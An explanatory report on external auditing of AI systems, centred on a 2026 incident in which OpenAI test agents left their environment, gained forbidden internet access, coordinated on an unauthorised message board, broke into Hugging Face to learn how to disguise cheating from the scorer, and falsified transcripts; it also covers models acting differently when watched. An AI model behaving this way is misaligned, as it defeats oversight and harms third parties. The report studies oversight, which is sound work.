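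Public agencies offer fewer openings of this kind. Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner, and the score determines what protection they get. Eticas proposed an internal audit to the interior ministry, but the government did not take it up, so Eticas compared VioGén's scores with a public record of women whose partners had killed them. A representative of the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors, also interviewed women who had been through the system, 31 of whom took part in the fieldwork.

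Eticas found that only one in seven women who asked the police for protection received it, and that officers raised VioGén's score in 5% of cases. Records of killings can help identify women whose risk VioGén underestimated, but measuring how often it was right about everyone else would require the ministry's full database.

Some systems respond only to real people. The insurer Zurich Seguros had a virtual assistant that estimated a customer's age, body mass and smoking status from their face on camera, then quoted a price for life insurance. Eticas planned to test it with 20 people who have Down syndrome and 20 who don't, and was still collecting data when it published the guide. With 20 people per group, the margin in the hiring example would be 27 points, so the test could detect only a large difference. The difference may well be large, since a pilot study with photographs from the internet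 had found that facial recognition performed significantly worse on people with Down syndrome.

Eticas advises auditors to check the law and a platform's terms of service before they start, and to drop the audit if they find no lawful way to access the system. Freedom-of-information requests are one lawful way to get information about public systems, though in Rotterdam the journalists got the training data only because the city made a mistake. People who test language models risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), and researchers have called for a "safe harbour" to protect them.

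Evaluators who have a company's permission can still run short of data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports severe limits on how fast they can send queries. Companies also update models mid-test, or switch to weaker versions without notice when demand is high. The evaluators may then be combining answers from two different models, which a larger sample won't fix. A company can also withhold the most important system. OpenAI did this in 2026, when outside investigators examining a security breach by its agents could not query the main model involved.

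Access to hidden layers, which helped most in the second and third tasks, is even rarer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) noted in January that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

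## Outside reviews of frontier AI developers

In July 2026, AI agents left a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and for the test it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products. OpenAI (2026) called the breach "unprecedented" and announced that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, would assess how the models had behaved.

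Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation, although the security firm CrowdStrike also advised OpenAI on its own inquiry. The breach triggered no legal duty to report it. California requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to report "critical safety incidents". But Goyal and colleagues explain that the term covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and these agents were being evaluated.

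### Six days at OpenAI's offices

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the terms of the review. On 29 July the three investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question and set the period, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the data came from the final week. The questions were factual and did not include a standard that OpenAI could pass or fail.

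The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke with nine researchers and received about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They also received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided for their analysis.

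The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The investigators also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. Pymetrics had given its auditors more freedom to publish.

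### What the investigators established

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

The review also found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off cheating as honest work. OpenAI had first said that they broke in to get the test's solutions, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as the outside report, adds that the scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to evade. The attack therefore could not have improved their scores. Because the two inquiries ran at the same time, it is unclear how much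 the outside investigators influenced OpenAI's revised account. But the investigators could hardly have found the motive without the agents' written reasoning, which only OpenAI could supply.

The test itself contributed. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

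To check whether OpenAI had given them enough evidence, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of this size could still miss a few important agents.

The reviewers first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Most of the others came only for the third visit. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" during that visit. If the review had ended after the planned two days, it might have reached different conclusions.

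The agents under examination had also falsified parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, which limits how far readers can trust the findings. Auditors usually worry about tampering by the company rather than by the system itself. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

The second problem was the volume of text. Many transcripts contained several million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. The investigators therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, for most of the analysis. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked what they could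 by hand, but say they are less sure of their conclusions than they would be for a simpler incident.

### What the terms put out of reach

| Subject | Outside investigation | OpenAI's own account |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' actions and reasoning, 7 to 13 July | Examined | Described |
| Related activity in May and after 13 July | Out of scope | Described |
| Why OpenAI did not notice sooner | Out of scope | Admits that it missed early signs |
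| How training produced the behaviour | Out of scope | Names four patterns, such as persisting with impossible tasks |
| Whether the agents would do worse things elsewhere | Out of scope | Reports one test of the effect of safeguards |
| Whether the remedies will work | Out of scope | Lists the remedies |

Readers have only OpenAI's word for most of what determines whether this could happen again. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it also says it improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the system may do less well on a different kind of incident. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

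The outside reviewers also could not query the internal model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevented outsiders from testing whether the model behaves the same way when its tasks are solvable. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation requires complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour. It would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and could take weeks or months.

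Some of the unanswered questions are about management more than models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, yet the company learned of the breach only about a week after it happened. Forlini adds that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt the company gave the agents.

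Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that it chose the investigators and decided what they saw. After an air crash in the United States, the manufacturer contributes technical experts, but the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, decides what to examine and publishes the findings. No agency has a comparable role for AI, and Cotra said afterwards that the public should not have to depend on companies to volunteer their data.

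### End to end for a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, most of them outside its developer's control, so an auditor cannot follow it from its purpose to its effects as they could a welfare model with one use. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides the work into three layers. A governance audit examines how the developer makes decisions, manages risks and assigns responsibility. A model audit tests the model's abilities and weaknesses after training and before release. An application audit examines a product built on the model, including whether it is lawful and how it affects people over time.

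The results of each audit are meant to inform the others. For example, if a model audit finds that a model invents facts when it lacks a document, the auditor of a medical product built on that model knows to test for this first. Auditing in layers also helps avoid the common mistake of treating a good result for the model as a good result for everything built on it. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product.

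The Hugging Face breach is hard to place in an audit sequence where model checks begin just before release, because the main model was never meant for release and the harm occurred during testing. An auditor could have found the weakness beforehand only by examining how OpenAI contained and monitored its experiments, which belongs to the governance layer. The outside investigators studied the models' behaviour in detail, but their terms of reference did not cover how well the safeguards worked.

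### A shop's chatbot on a bought model

Suppose a furniture retailer runs a customer chatbot on a language model that it rents from a developer. The retailer writes the chatbot's instructions, connects it to the returns policy and decides when a customer can talk to a person. In March, the retailer's auditor checks a random sample of 400 answers about returns and finds 12 wrong (3%). Most of the wrong answers promise refunds on made-to-order sofas, which the retailer does not take back. In April, she checks another 400 and finds 30 wrong (7.5%).

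The increase is 4.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so it is probably not due to chance. The retailer has changed nothing, but the developer updated the model between the two checks. If the developer still offers the old version, the auditor can test whether the update caused the increase by putting the same questions to both versions, with identical instructions and documents. Even then, she would not learn which part of the update was responsible.

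| Evidence | Retailer | Developer | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves an update and who can stop it | Published policies and the contract | All of it | Published policies |
| Parameters, training data and internal tests | Only what the developer discloses | All of it | Only what the developer discloses |
| The model's answers | Any query it pays for | Any query | Answers from the chatbot |
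| Chatbot instructions and returns policy | All of it | What the retailer sends with each query | The published returns policy |
| Conversations | Whatever it stores | What the contract lets it keep | Their own |
| Refunds, complaints and lost sales | All of it | What the retailer reports | Their own case |

An auditor hired by the retailer starts with the evidence in the retailer's column. An auditor hired by the developer could read every parameter and still miss the problem, because the developer has no reason to test sofa returns. The updated model might even do better on average in the developer's tests. If the two companies were audited separately, both could pass while customers got worse answers.

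In a governance audit, reviewers could check whether the developer warns its customers before an update, keeps old versions available and acts on reports of new errors. The retailer can also protect itself, for example by having a person confirm any promise of a refund.

### Illinois and the White House accord

Two new American schemes focus on the developers, so neither would require anyone to check the retailer's chatbot. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law of this kind.

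The other scheme starts sooner but is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord had no dates until the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Each company now has until 31 December to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

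The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They are therefore due to hire auditors before settling the standards that the auditors would presumably check.

### Who may audit

Proposals for outside assessment differ in who would do the work. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the American advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, lists several options: independent audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify models, a single testing organisation, a government body that approves systems before release, and outsiders stationed inside AI companies. The centre warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most serious risks or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on hiring tools as a scheme too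 narrow to change much.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that *embedded evaluators*, outsiders stationed inside companies, should have about as much access as a company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. They would have far more time than the six days at OpenAI, but they would also be closer to the people they evaluate. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, predicts that evaluators who have a desk and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both are quoted in Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

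Chiodo thinks auditors need access to staff more than to documents, because a million files are useless to someone who can't find the right one. The OpenAI investigators relied on conversations with researchers to learn how the company had put their data together, which supports this view. Financial auditing offers a partial remedy for auditors growing too close to the companies they audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, requires the partner who leads a public company's audit to hand over to someone else after five years. AI companies could also rotate embedded evaluators, though each newcomer would need time to learn the systems.

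Amodei would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from evaluators' reports, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Edwards doubts that this distinction would be respected, because she expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. The statement on redactions in the OpenAI report offers some protection, because it lets evaluators tell readers that something important is missing even if they can't reveal what it is.

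Avani Desai, chief executive of the auditing firm Schellman, objects that the White House accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have its safety controls assessed by the firm that designed them, or limit the audit to areas where it expects good results. Desai calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate (*Schellman CEO*, 2026).

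Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from such rules. The rules might also make it harder for small research groups such as METR to do this work. Still, Desai acknowledges that neither technical evaluators nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Evaluators understand the models, while auditors know how to test whether a company follows its own controls, and the Hugging Face breach involved failures in both areas.

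*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) supports Desai's main point. It compares audit systems in finance, environmental regulation, health and other fields, and finds that they vary widely and that their effect depends on details such as how auditors are chosen, what they can see and what happens to their findings. It proposes a national system for reporting AI incidents and a board to oversee auditors, like the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. Such a board would do more than accreditation alone because it could review finished audits and penalise bad ones.

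### Who chooses and pays

Many organisations that assess AI are small, and Tech Policy Press warns that they could become financially dependent on the companies they assess. METR avoids this by refusing payment for such work, but assessors that do so need other funding, and grants may not cover yearly audits of every large developer.

Some advocates want private bodies to set safety standards and verify that companies meet them, under government supervision. They argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that competing verifiers could keep their standards up to date. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers choose their verifiers. Competition might improve technical quality, but it could also reward whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy. Anthropic has proposed licensing evaluators, pooling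 the money that pays them and preventing developers from shopping for lenient ones, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for private verification.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Factories there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't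 show how much each contributed.

The White House accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, as the factories originally did. A central fund would be fairly easy to copy, since six companies could pay into it in proportion to their size. Random assignment would be harder because there may be only a few qualified teams, some of which already work with the companies. Repeating the measurements is harder still, because a developer may have replaced the model by the time a second team arrives, and most of its risks have no agreed limit. A factory inspector can return to a chimney with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit.

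### Whether methods can keep pace

That lack of agreed limits is also a problem for audits. According to Krywko, there is no standard for what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves. An auditor could start with the company's own promises. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all tests and training in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor could use the logs to check whether OpenAI followed both rules, without deciding how much risk is acceptable. But she would be using the company's own standard, with the same weakness as in SMACTR.

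Yearly audits may also be too slow. The agents at OpenAI went from setting up the July message board to breaking into Hugging Face in about three days. An annual audit could establish whether monitoring was in place, but only the monitoring could give warning in time. Some auditors already work at shorter intervals. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' professional body and the certifier AIUC that combines a conventional review of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

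Models can also behave differently when an evaluator is watching. In August 2026, the non-profit research lab Transluce reported that frontier models respond differently to the same tasks when the user's apparent identity changes. When the user appeared to work for an AI company, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. The average effect was small, but an auditor who queries a model under her own name could get a slightly too favourable impression of it. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

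Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign of being checked. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they occur. Auditors probably need both these samples and deliberate tests. Records of real use could have exposed the message board at OpenAI in May, and giving agents impossible tasks in a sealed environment might have revealed the tendency before anyone ran the full test.

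Either approach needs qualified auditors. Chiodo thinks an audit team should include an expert for every role in the development team, since nobody else could judge that part of the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote in August 2025 that few outside organisations worked in this field and that their methods were still developing. Six companies now have to find auditors by the same date.
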